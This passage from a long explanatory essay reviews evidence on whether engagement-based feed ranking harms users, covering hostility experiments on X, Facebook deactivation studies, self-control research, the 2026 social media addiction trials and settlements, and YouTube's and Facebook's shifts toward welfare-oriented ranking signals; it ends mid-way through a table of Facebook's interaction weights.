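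The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. Of the 1,256 people who finished it, 727 took part in a trial that reduced exposure to hostile posts. The extension moved these posts so far down the feed that the treatment group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group, though anyone who scrolled far enough could still find them. The other 529 took part in a trial that increased exposure by 23% by adding hostile posts from other participants' feeds. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

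People who saw less hostility rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, anger fell by 5.1 points and sadness by 3.7 on a 100-point scale when people saw less hostility, and anger rose by 5.1 and sadness by 4.4 when they saw more. Calm and excitement didn't change. When participants looked back on the week, the treatment and control groups reported about the same emotions, so the effect on mood was probably brief.

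Engagement ranking fell short on mood here, since a different arrangement of largely the same posts left people less angry and less sad while they read. But the harm was far from a degenerate outcome. Before the changes began, hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw, even though the study included only people with some politics in their feeds. Participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, and half of them for less than 20.

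The result would also point to a decline if stronger engagement ranking increased hostility. In Piccardi and colleagues' data, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts, surprisingly, got no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, engagement ranking should favour politics without particularly favouring hostility. Milli and colleagues, however, found that it also made the political part of the feed more hostile.

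Both findings could be right, because Piccardi and colleagues measured engagement only among posts that X had already selected. Engagement among those posts is weak evidence of why X selected them. For example, if a post must be either hostile or unusually interesting to reach the feed, the moderate posts there will be the most interesting moderate posts on X. They may draw as much engagement as the hostile posts, even though the hostile posts were selected for their hostility. Selection had a similar effect in the bell-curve example of 1,000 rankings, where a correlation of 0.5 shrank to about 0.15 among the selected options.

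### What a calmer feed costs the company

If hostile posts bring in little engagement, a company could remove them at almost no cost. Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts, and concluded that any effect would be small, but their figures don't rule out a larger one. People shown less hostility liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group (a 16% drop), and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74% (a 38% drop). Drops of this size could easily be chance in a trial of 727 people, but a company that found them in a test on a million users would probably reject the change.

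Larger trials give mixed results. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two randomized trials of content filters that Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, ran on 200,000 of its users in total. One filter used a classifier to score posts and comments as soon as people wrote them. The trials tested whether filtering would draw more people into conversations, reduce new offensive posts or bring users back more often. Filtering changed what people saw but not how they behaved, so it neither increased engagement nor drove users away. Arguments between neighbours may be less appealing than arguments on X, so the result may not hold there.

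In another field experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the experiment provided causal evidence that toxic content raises engagement. Stray and colleagues then ran the largest test so far of alternatives to commercial ranking. They invited researchers to propose better algorithms, had judges choose among the entries, and added two of their own. They tested five algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 American election. One algorithm moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning. Another did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, a fourth replaced them with ones that a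 language model expected both parties to value, and the last added news from reliable outlets.

Averaged over all five calmer feeds, the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Compared with the commercial feeds, daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that reducing polarization needn't conflict with a business that depends on engagement.

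However, people with the new feeds reported slightly worse experiences on social media, and their well-being didn't measurably change. If engagement ranking left a large shortfall in user welfare that any well-meaning expert could fix, at least one of these measures should have improved. The five algorithms were designed to benefit society, and none ranked posts by what the individual user said she wanted, so the result doesn't rule out that such a feed would make users better off. The algorithms also changed feeds only on desktop computers, not on phones. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that less outrage makes users happier.

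Averages may also hide opposite effects on different people. Kalra's *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment on ShareChat, an Indian social media platform, that replaced algorithmic ranking with randomly chosen posts for some users. The share of toxic posts fell for the fifth of users who had been seeing the most of them and rose for the fifth who had been seeing the least. The algorithm had been concentrating toxic posts on people who engaged with them and keeping them away from people who didn't. The experiment doesn't show whether the users who had been seeing the most toxic posts wanted them or only reacted to them, which is the most important question for welfare.

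### Why many studies find no effect on attitudes

The evidence against a harmful effect comes mainly from studies of political attitudes. In the most important, published in 2023, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 American election campaign. The change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes up to three months later. Other experiments with Meta, which limited reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources, also did not change attitudes.

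Critics object that Meta was making emergency changes to its ranking around the same election. If those changes suppressed inflammatory posts, the ranked feed in the experiment was milder than Facebook's usual one, and the study would underestimate the effect of ordinary engagement ranking. This is a reasonable worry about how far the result generalizes, but it isn't evidence that the usual ranking has an effect, and the two feeds in the experiment still differed a good deal in their political content. Independent research can have the same problem, since a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone.

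*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation of the null result. In its seven-week experiment on X, turning the algorithm on changed people's political views, but turning it off had no comparable effect. People who turned it on moved 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions on policy and current events. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president.

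Guess and colleagues tested only the effect of removing the algorithm, which is a poor way to find out whether it had already influenced people. On X, the conservative activists whom people had followed because of the algorithm stayed in their feeds after it was turned off. Another possible explanation is that people who start with the chronological feed differ from those who start with the algorithm. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who change a default may also respond differently to what they read. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they couldn't adjust for personality.

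These shifts in opinion are evidence that a feed can change its users, which is part of Russell's worry. Moving to the right doesn't in itself make anyone worse off, so the shifts aren't evidence of lower welfare. Gauthier and colleagues asked about life satisfaction and found no significant effect. They also found none on affective polarization, the dislike of people in the other party, though Russell's argument about extremes would suggest a change there. Much of what the algorithm added was harmless. The largest increase was in posts from entertainment accounts, up 9.1 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for all political posts.

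Differences in the amount of hostility removed may explain why there was no effect on polarization, even though Piccardi and colleagues produced warmer feelings in a week. Their extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%. By Milli and colleagues' figures, switching from the engagement feed to the chronological one lowers the share of political tweets that express hostility from 46% to 38%, a cut of only about 17%. If the effect is proportional, a 17% cut would warm people's feelings by about 0.4 degrees. The margin of error in Piccardi and colleagues' estimate was nearly two degrees, so a typical survey would miss an effect that small. The comparison is rough because the two studies define hostility differently, but it suggests that even if hostile posts affect people and engagement ranking adds more of them, the ranking may have little effect on how people feel about each other.

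Research also gives limited support to the idea that recommendations trap people in extreme or one-sided content. Gauthier and colleagues summarize studies of Google's search engine and YouTube as finding little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which an algorithm surrounds users with views they already hold. On YouTube, people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other websites, which suggests that they were looking for such content. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* describes automated Twitter accounts that started by following news sources from different parts of the political spectrum. After five months, what a bot saw depended strongly on the first account it had followed, but the researchers found no evidence that bias in Twitter's feed was responsible.

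Some evidence points the other way. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that Twitter's algorithm amplified posts by far-left accounts by about 22% for far-left users who followed them. That estimate comes from 51 people, and the true value could plausibly be between 5% and 43%. For the same users, the amplification disappeared for accounts further from their own views. The audit covered accounts that people followed, while Milli and colleagues' engagement feed also included strangers. A feed could therefore favour a user's allies among the people she follows and still show her more opponents from outside that group.

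None of these studies of one-sided content measures welfare. Studies that use bots can record what a platform serves, but not whether users regret reading it. An extreme channel may make even the people who seek it out miserable, so their choice to subscribe shows only that the algorithm didn't lead them there.

### What a comparison between two feeds misses

All of these experiments compare feeds on a platform that engagement ranking has already shaped, so even the chronological feed on X reflects some optimization, though less than the algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one followed different accounts by the end of the seven-week experiment. As a result, their *chronological* feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who stayed on the chronological feed throughout.

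The same applies to the people who write the posts. If they have learned that anger gets attention, both of a user's feeds will be angrier, and comparing the two will miss that part of the harm. Milli and colleagues accept that the long-term effects of engagement ranking may be larger than the differences they measured. Stray and colleagues likewise expect that their algorithms would reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone, because posters would then have a reason to write differently. An experiment on a few thousand people with a browser extension is too small to give posters that reason.

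So welfare could have declined across a whole platform even if every comparison between its feeds showed only a modest shortfall. It could also have held steady, and the anger in people's chronological feeds could reflect a decade in which people were angry for other reasons. To tell which happened, a platform would have to change the ranking for everyone in some countries but not in others, and keep the change in place long enough for people to adapt what they post.

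## Is compulsive use a welfare loss caused by optimization?

Compulsive use is use that continues after the person would rather have stopped. If ranking causes it, engagement fails directly as a welfare proxy, because it rises during the minutes the user regrets. But people could use social media more than they want to for other reasons. Researchers have good experimental evidence that some use is unwanted, and little evidence on whether ranking causes it.

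### How much use people would rather avoid

Complaints about overuse are common. *Self-Control in Cyberspace* (2019), a review of tools for limiting device use, mentions a survey by Ko and colleagues in which 64% of smartphone users thought they overused their phones and 60% wanted to change. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites Reinecke and Hofmann's finding that more than half of all social media sessions conflict with another important goal. Neither figure proves much about welfare. Someone who watches videos instead of ironing has a goal conflict but may have chosen well, and people can say in a survey that they should use their phones less without having to give anything up.

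In *Digital Addiction*, the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with 1,933 participants. They paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of social media and similar apps, and let some set limits on their own future screen time. A person with perfect self-control has no use for such a limit, since she can stop whenever she wants. So if people set limits and then use their phones less, they must have expected to use them more than they wanted to.

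The limits cut use by about 16%. The payments cut it by much more. People who had received them still used the apps less after the money stopped, which suggests use is partly a habit. The economists fitted a model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. In a policy brief, also called *Digital addiction* (2026), they round this to about a third.

The 31% is an estimate of how much less people would use the apps if temptation had no effect on them. It is about twice the drop that the limits produced. That gap makes sense if people set their limits too loosely because they underestimate their own temptation, and if excess use today makes use tomorrow more likely. The experiment found signs that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay little attention to how habits form. Still, the exact figure depends on the model, so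 "a substantial minority of use" is a safer reading than 31%.

Even if the figure is right, people may lose less than 31% of the benefit. Suppose a user spends 100 minutes a day on an app and would spend 69 if she had perfect self-control. The first minute is worth 10 cents more to her than anything else she could do with it, and this gain shrinks in a straight line until it reaches zero at minute 69. The wanted minutes are then worth $3.45. If the value keeps falling at the same rate, she is losing about 4.5 cents a minute by minute 100, so the 31 unwanted minutes cost her about 70 cents, or about a fifth of the benefit. She is still $2.75 a day better off with the app than without it.

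The straight line matters a lot here because it makes the earliest unwanted minutes almost worth having. In the two-selves model, where every unwanted item is worth nothing, the loss could cancel the whole benefit. In either case, self-control problems on this scale leave users with less benefit than they could have had. To show that optimization reduced that benefit, the economists would have needed to compare the apps with less optimized versions.

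### What people charge to leave, and how they feel afterwards

Another way to measure how an app affects people is to have some of them stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) asked Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then randomly selected some of the people who had asked for roughly that amount or less and paid them to deactivate.

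People who left Facebook for the four weeks gained about an hour a day. They spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone, and they knew less about the news. Their self-reported well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. After the four weeks, they still used Facebook less than the people who had stayed.

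*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger experiments run before the 2020 election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first week. The difference for Instagram was 0.041. An exploratory analysis suggested that people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect.

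Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being* reports over 35,000 participants and effects 15% and 22% as large as those of an average psychological intervention. It assigns the 15% to Facebook, which looks like a mistake, since Facebook had the larger effect.

So people demand a good deal of money to give up something that, on average, slightly worsens their mood. For someone who uses Facebook for an hour a day, $100 for four weeks is about $3.60 an hour. We can't convert between that and 0.09 standard deviations of well-being, but the two results seem to have opposite signs.

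They can both be right, because the price covers anything the user cares about, including party invitations, news and contact with a cousin abroad, while a mood index only measures how she has been feeling. Someone could reasonably pay to stay informed about politics even though it depresses her. The price is the better measure if welfare means getting what one wants, and the mood index is better if it means pleasant experience.

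But people also set this price in advance, while in the habit of using the app, and they may be wrong. In the 2018 experiment, people who had spent four weeks without Facebook then asked for up to 14% less money to stay away. The researchers concluded that standard measures may overstate what Facebook is worth to its users. A 14% correction would still leave a price of $86, so mistaken forecasts of this kind explain only a small part of the gap.

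Selection makes the mood results harder to generalize. The comparison excluded people who would have demanded $500 to leave Facebook, and they may be the ones who would have missed it most. On the other hand, participants left while nearly everyone they knew stayed, which may have made life without Facebook worse than it would be if their friends had left too.

### Apps that people would rather nobody had

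In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) examined that last possibility with college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They first asked the usual question of how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate her account while others kept theirs. They then asked how much she would pay, or need to be paid, to have everyone, including her, deactivate together. The students had a reason to answer honestly because their answers could determine real payments and deactivations.

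In the 2023 working paper, students wanted roughly $50 to quit Instagram on their own for four weeks, but on average they would have paid about $10 to have the other students at their college quit with them. They wanted a little more to quit TikTok on their own, and would have paid more than they would for Instagram to have everyone quit together. Both apps make their users better off by the standard measure, but worse off on average once the cost of being left out is taken into account. Large shares of each app's active users would prefer that it did not exist.

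The Instagram figures fit a student with the following three values:

| Situation | Value to her |
|---|---|
| Nobody at her college has the app | $0 |
| Everyone has it, including her | −$10 |
| Everyone has it except her | −$60 |

If everyone else is on the app, she gains $50 by joining them. She joins, opens it every day, and would refuse $40 to give it up. Both her engagement and her price for leaving suggest that the app is doing her good, but she would be $10 better off if nobody had it. Asking people what they would pay usually measures welfare more carefully than counting their clicks. In a trap like this, both methods fail because each student chooses only for herself.

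If engagement was a proxy for what the app adds to her life, this outcome is degenerate or slightly worse, since the app now takes something away. But if it was a proxy for how well her life goes, almost all of that value remains, because the loss is about $10 a month. The students' answers also cover only four weeks and one college. A world without Instagram would presumably have other apps, some of them also traps.

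A trap of this kind can form without any ranking, as long as enough other people use the app to make staying away unpleasant. A group chat that nobody enjoys can trap its members in the same way. A company that optimizes for engagement might make staying away more unpleasant, for example by prompting users to invite their friends, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the students' discomfort came from anything the companies had tuned.

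### Facebook before the feed

Evidence from deactivation also doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because people who leave Facebook lose everything else on it too, including notifications and comparisons with other people's holidays.

Studying Facebook before it ranked anything is one way to separate the effects of ranking from those of the rest of the site. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages over the next two and a half years. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined these rollout dates with a long-running survey of students' health. They compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes over the same months at colleges that did not yet have it.

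Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations on an index of symptoms when Facebook arrived. More of them also said that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. Braghieri and colleagues think the most likely cause is unfavourable comparisons with other students.

*thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a statistics blog post about the study, points out that the Facebook of those years had profiles and friends but no feed of content and no general photo sharing. A ranking algorithm would therefore have had nothing to rank. If the estimate is right, a social network can make its users feel worse without engagement-based ranking.

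The estimate depends on the assumption that, without Facebook, mental health would have followed parallel paths at the colleges that got it early and those that got it late. Facebook started at selective universities, where students' mental health may have been changing differently anyway. The researchers use several comparisons to address this, but nobody can fully check the assumption.

Ranking may have added harm even though leaving the modern, heavily optimized Facebook brings a gain of only 0.060 standard deviations, less than the 0.085 of harm done by Facebook without a feed. The two figures are hard to compare because the rollout put a whole campus on Facebook at once, while a deactivation experiment takes off one person and leaves her friends there. That difference would have mattered to Bursztyn and colleagues' students. If being the only one absent is unpleasant, deactivation experiments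 understate how much better people would feel if the platform disappeared, and the modern platform could be considerably worse than the old one. The two studies also use different mental health questions, and college students in 2005 were not much like Facebook users over 35 in 2020.

The early rollout therefore undermines the common argument that harm from today's platforms must come from their algorithms. It does not show how much harm the algorithms have added since.

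### Changing one feature at a time

To show that ranking causes compulsive use, a researcher would have to change only the ranking and measure how much *unwanted* use falls. Several experiments do part of this.

Some experiments reduce or remove the feed. In a field experiment with 138 Facebook users, Holzer and others at the University of Neuchâtel cut the newsfeed to a minimum for one group, whose time on Facebook fell by 64%. Another group started with a reduced feed and could choose what to put back, and their time fell by 39%. In *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), 58 students either had their newsfeed removed, were regularly reminded of what they had come to Facebook to do, or, as a control, saw a different background colour. Removing the feed and giving reminders both helped students stay on task. Some who lost the feed worried about missing information, and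 many found the reminders annoying.

These results show that the feed accounts for most of the time people spend on Facebook, so a ranking algorithm could influence much of that time. But removing a chronological feed would save time too, and nobody in these experiments had one, so the results don't isolate the effect of ranking. The group in Holzer's experiment that could rebuild its feed put some content back but still spent 39% less time than before. This suggests that its members hadn't wanted everything the default feed gave them, although not bothering to change settings could produce the same result.

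Other experiments alter infinite scroll, the design in which new posts keep loading as the user scrolls. *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024) compared it with a version in which people had to react to each post before seeing the next. The 30 participants remembered posts better with the second version, which suggests that infinite scroll encourages people to look at posts without taking them in. Most of them also found the second version frustrating. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) tested interruptions for a week with 104 users of short-video apps, comparing an ordinary pop-up with obstacles that gradually get stronger as the person keeps watching. Because every version kept infinite scroll, the results are more useful for designing interruptions than for judging whether infinite scroll is to blame for compulsive use.

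The experiments that changed only the ranking are the two described earlier in the discussion of outrage. When Guess and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, they used the platforms less. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm also raised engagement. So ranking causes some use, but neither experiment was designed to test whether people wanted that use.

A company's logs would look the same whether a chronological feed cut the time a user wanted to spend on an app or the time she didn't. If she spends 100 minutes a day on the app, 31 of them unwanted, and the feed cuts her total to 80, she might have lost 20 unwanted minutes because she finds it easier to stop scrolling. She would then be better off. But she might instead have lost 20 minutes she wanted because good posts are harder to find, which would leave her worse off and still spending 31 unwanted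 minutes a day.

Gauthier and colleagues asked about life satisfaction and found no significant effect, but this is weak reassurance. About 3,800 of their participants were using the algorithmic feed when the experiment began. If half of them switched away from it, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about 0.06 standard deviations before any statistical adjustment, which is as large as the effect of giving up Facebook in 2020. Even if ranking caused all of Facebook's effect on mood, an experiment of this size might miss it.

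A better test would combine the two kinds of experiment. Researchers could assign people to a ranked or a chronological feed and offer everyone the chance to set a time limit in advance. If ranking causes unwanted use, people with the ranked feed should want tighter limits and break them more often. This is feasible to measure, since the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority recorded whether people kept using an app after reaching their self-set time limits in a randomized field experiment, *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025). Platforms could run the combined test on millions of users in a few weeks, but none has published the results of one.

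### Whether to call it addiction

Economists, psychologists and lawyers mean different things by "addiction", and this has confused the argument about how many people are affected. In *Digital Addiction* it means a habit combined with a self-control problem, which nearly everyone has to some degree. Clinicians reserve it for people who can't stop despite serious damage to their lives.

In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), the psychologists Anderson and Wood argue that the clinical term "addiction" fits very few users. They asked American adults who use Instagram whether they felt addicted and whether they had symptoms such as withdrawal. About 18% felt at least somewhat addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. Ahene, in *Most Instagram users overestimate their addiction to social media*, calculates that this 2% is about 2.4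 million Americans. Ahene adds that, according to Anderson and Wood, even this may be too many, because people have learned from news coverage to describe themselves in terms of addiction.

Anderson and Wood think most heavy use is habit, an action that a familiar cue sets off without much thought, such as picking up a phone when the lift doors close. They also tested whether calling heavy use an addiction does harm. Nature Asia (2025) reports that users led to think of their use as an addiction blamed both themselves and the platform more for it. Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) adds that believing oneself addicted makes self-control harder. If this is right, some of the loss of control that people report in surveys comes from the public discussion of addiction and not from the apps.

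The clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi takes a similar view of children. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes her at length as saying that "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people whose use seriously impairs their lives, but the wrong one for the vast majority. She also thinks that keeping the term narrow strengthens the case against the platforms. In her view, the claim about those few people has driven the lawsuits and regulatory pressure, and applying the word to average use shifts attention from fixing the design to diagnosing individuals.

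Jason Nagata, a pediatrician at the University of California, San Francisco, studies children rather than adults, and his findings are more worrying. According to KIOS's *Research points to how companies could make social media less addictive*, about 16% of the 11- and 12-year-olds in his research said they had tried to use social media less and failed, and 23% spent a lot of time thinking about their apps. Children with addictive patterns of use were more likely to have depression, attention problems and sleep disturbance a year later, even after he adjusted for their initial mental health. That adjustment makes it less likely that earlier depression caused the use, but family trouble that began during the year could still have caused both.

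These researchers use different terms, but they disagree less than those terms imply. It is quite possible that 2% of adults have something like a clinical addiction, that 16% of young adolescents have tried and failed to cut down, and that self-control problems cause 31% of all use. People can be worse off without having a diagnosable addiction. Habit doesn't excuse the platforms either, because notifications are among the cues that trigger it, and companies choose when to send them.

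Anderson and Wood's participants spent an average of 10.5 hours a week on Instagram, but the heaviest user spent 74, or more than ten hours a day. That is close to the most use an app can get from one person, so it is relevant to whether feeds are approaching a degenerate outcome. But the hours alone don't show whether this user gets almost nothing from the app. She might run a business on Instagram, and in this study the amount of use did not by itself determine the risk of addiction. If a few people have come close to a degenerate outcome, that fits the prediction that declines begin with the heaviest users, but it also fits the simpler explanation that these people were already in trouble and would otherwise have spent ten hours a day on something else.

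### The 2026 trials

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury heard the case of one such heavy user, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM or Kaley. She said she had started on YouTube at six and was on social media "all day long" as a child. Her lawyers argued that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters caused her compulsive use, and that this use worsened her depression and poor body image. On 25 March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%.

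KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes some of the internal documents that the plaintiff's lawyers showed the jury. One Meta document reads, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Another recorded that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram requires users to be at least 13. These documents are good evidence that Meta tracked how reliably children returned and wanted more of them to do so, but they don't show that Meta took returning as a sign that a child was happy.

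Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the case for engagement as a welfare proxy in court when he asked, if people weren't having a good experience, "why would they keep using the product?" Experiments on adults show that people keep using an app partly because they find it hard to stop and partly because everyone else uses it.

The defence pointed out that KGM had been abused at home and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. YouTube said its data showed that she had spent about a minute a day on Shorts, its infinitely scrolling video feed. AP's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) explains that the jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. It didn't have to decide whether the apps had caused her illness. Nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim, and ten did.

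The verdict establishes that ten jurors, after about a month of evidence, thought two companies had been careless in designing or operating their products and that this had contributed substantially to one woman's suffering. It can't show how common such harm is. It is also a particularly poor guide to the effects of ranking, which affects people mainly by choosing the content they see. American law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the jurors had to disregard the content of the posts and videos that KGM saw. She also encountered the design features at issue together, and no witness could say what would have happened to her if only autoplay had been switched off.

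The jury also found that both companies knew their platforms could be dangerous for minors and failed to warn of the danger. That makes the case less informative about whether proxies fail, because harm a company knowingly accepted is mostly evidence about its incentives.

A New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million the day before, but that case was mainly about exposing children to sexual predators and misleading the public about safety. The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026) puts the combined penalty in New Mexico at $942 million. A New Mexico judge's $25 billion order against Meta in October concerned privacy, not compulsive use.

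In June, the Los Angeles judge rejected Meta and Google's request to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal in July.

Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that Meta's lawyers would set out their arguments in later filings.

Most of the cases that followed ended in settlements. In the spring, Meta, Snap, TikTok and Google agreed to pay a Kentucky school district about $27 million. None admitted wrongdoing, according to AFP's *Social Media Giants Paid $27m In US School Lawsuit Settlement* (2026). In August, several days into a federal trial, Meta settled with nearly every American state and territory. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) gives the sum as $17.1 billion,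 while other reports range from under $17 billion to more than $18 billion.

A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers' claims, was due to open in early November. Meta settled with both, and Snap, the last defendant, settled during jury selection. Cybernews' *Snap settles teen harm lawsuit over Snapchat’s addictive features* says the next test trials should begin in March 2027. A settlement is even weaker evidence than a verdict of what caused the harm, since a company may pay to avoid the cost of a trial or to keep its chief executive off the witness stand.

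The August settlement may produce better evidence than any of the trials. Meta agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers, and part of the deal depends on YouTube and TikTok making similar changes, such as limits on daily screen time. If the companies introduced these changes one at a time, and in some states before others, researchers could see which changes reduced the use that teenagers want to avoid. If the companies introduce them all everywhere at once, researchers will again be unable to tell what the ranking caused.

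## What happened when platforms tried to optimize time well spent

Years before the settlements, some companies tried to rank content by something closer to welfare than engagement is. Tristan Harris was the best-known advocate of this idea. In 2013, as a product manager at Google, he circulated a slide deck urging colleagues to respect users' attention. He became a design ethicist there and later left to run Time Well Spent, a campaign for companies to judge their products by whether people are glad they spent time on them.

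In his 2016 essay *How Technology Hijacks People's Minds*, Harris compared refreshing a feed to playing a slot machine, because the rewards of both are unpredictable. He also argued that autoplay and bottomless feeds remove the points where people would otherwise stop. He wanted companies to change what they measure, and in a 2014 talk he gave the example of Couchsurfing, a website for travellers who want to stay in strangers' homes. Couchsurfing estimated how many hours a host and guest had spent together, asked both how good the experience had been, and subtracted the time they had spent on the website.

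Harris's evidence for his diagnosis was limited to what he had seen inside the industry and an analogy with psychologists' experiments on unpredictable rewards. The campaign later worked with Moment, an app that tracks screen time, and found that people who were unhappy with their use of an app spent more than twice as long on it, on average, as people who were happy with theirs. This could be because people have trouble stopping, or because unhappy people use their phones more. None of this evidence shows that optimizing a feed for a different target would leave anyone better off.

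### YouTube's changes of target

YouTube's early recommendations aimed at clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. A click counted as a success even if the viewer saw that the video wasn't what it claimed to be and left at once. In 2012 YouTube switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that clicks fell at first, but more people kept coming back in the long run. The paper combines public evidence and leaked documents with what academics and staff from seven large platforms shared at a day-long workshop.

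Watch time is a better measure than clicks because a disappointed viewer leaves early. But it still measures engagement, and in the two-selves model it goes up when videos become more compulsive and stays the same when they become more valuable. YouTube had a version of this problem with videos it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style", which people watched a lot. When YouTube moved them down the ranking, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group that kept the old ranking.

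YouTube also began asking a sample of viewers what they thought of particular videos. It trained a neural network to predict how everyone else would answer, and it uses the predictions in its ranking. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, wrote in 2021 that YouTube counts time as "valued" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars out of five. This corrects the assumption that an hour someone regrets is worth as much as an hour she enjoyed. The correction may be weak, because workshop participants said people rarely give anything below a four. In one survey, YouTube tried to get around this by offering "not good" and then four grades of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding".

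Each of YouTube's changes fixed a real fault in the previous measure. However, the published results cover whether viewers watched more and came back, and people also come back to things they can't resist. These results show that the better proxies helped YouTube but only suggest that they helped viewers.

The results also show how easily a company can miss an improvement. Cunningham and colleagues say platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks. A test of that length would probably have counted against moving tabloid videos down. Facebook saw the reverse when it removed some quality terms, such as clickbait penalties, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Engagement over a few weeks can therefore be a bad proxy even for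 engagement over a few years.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook made a larger change and explicitly justified it by its users' welfare. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company had a responsibility to make its services "good for people's well-being" (Reuters, 2018). The New York Times' *Facebook Overhauls News Feed to Focus on What Friends and Family Share* (2018) described the aim as ensuring that users' time on the site was well spent. Facebook would show more posts from friends and family and fewer viral videos and news articles. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the ranking would favour posts that spark conversations.

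A month earlier, *Hard Questions* (Ginsberg and Burke, 2017) had set out the research behind the change. Ginsberg and Burke, who both worked for Facebook, concluded that passive use tends to make people feel worse, while contact with friends tends to make them feel better. In one experiment, students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends there. In a study with Carnegie Mellon University, people who exchanged more messages, comments and posts, especially with close friends, reported less loneliness and depression, but merely broadcasting updates didn't help.

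This research supported encouraging conversations between close friends, but not interaction in general. Ginsberg and Burke even cite a study in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health.

Facebook also had a business reason to act. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people were writing fewer posts of their own. Staff feared that users might eventually leave, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents. Axios' *Facebook chooses friends over publishers* (2018) reported that Facebook would measure success by engagement, such as comments, instead of time spent. So Facebook's new target, which it had chosen partly for the sake of welfare, was still a measure of engagement.

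### How the score worked

The company called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and staff built the first version in just over a month. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the internal documents, describes how staff chose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback were meaningful to give and receive. They also looked at experiments in which some posts had received a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore reflected both what people found meaningful and what would keep them posting.

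| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
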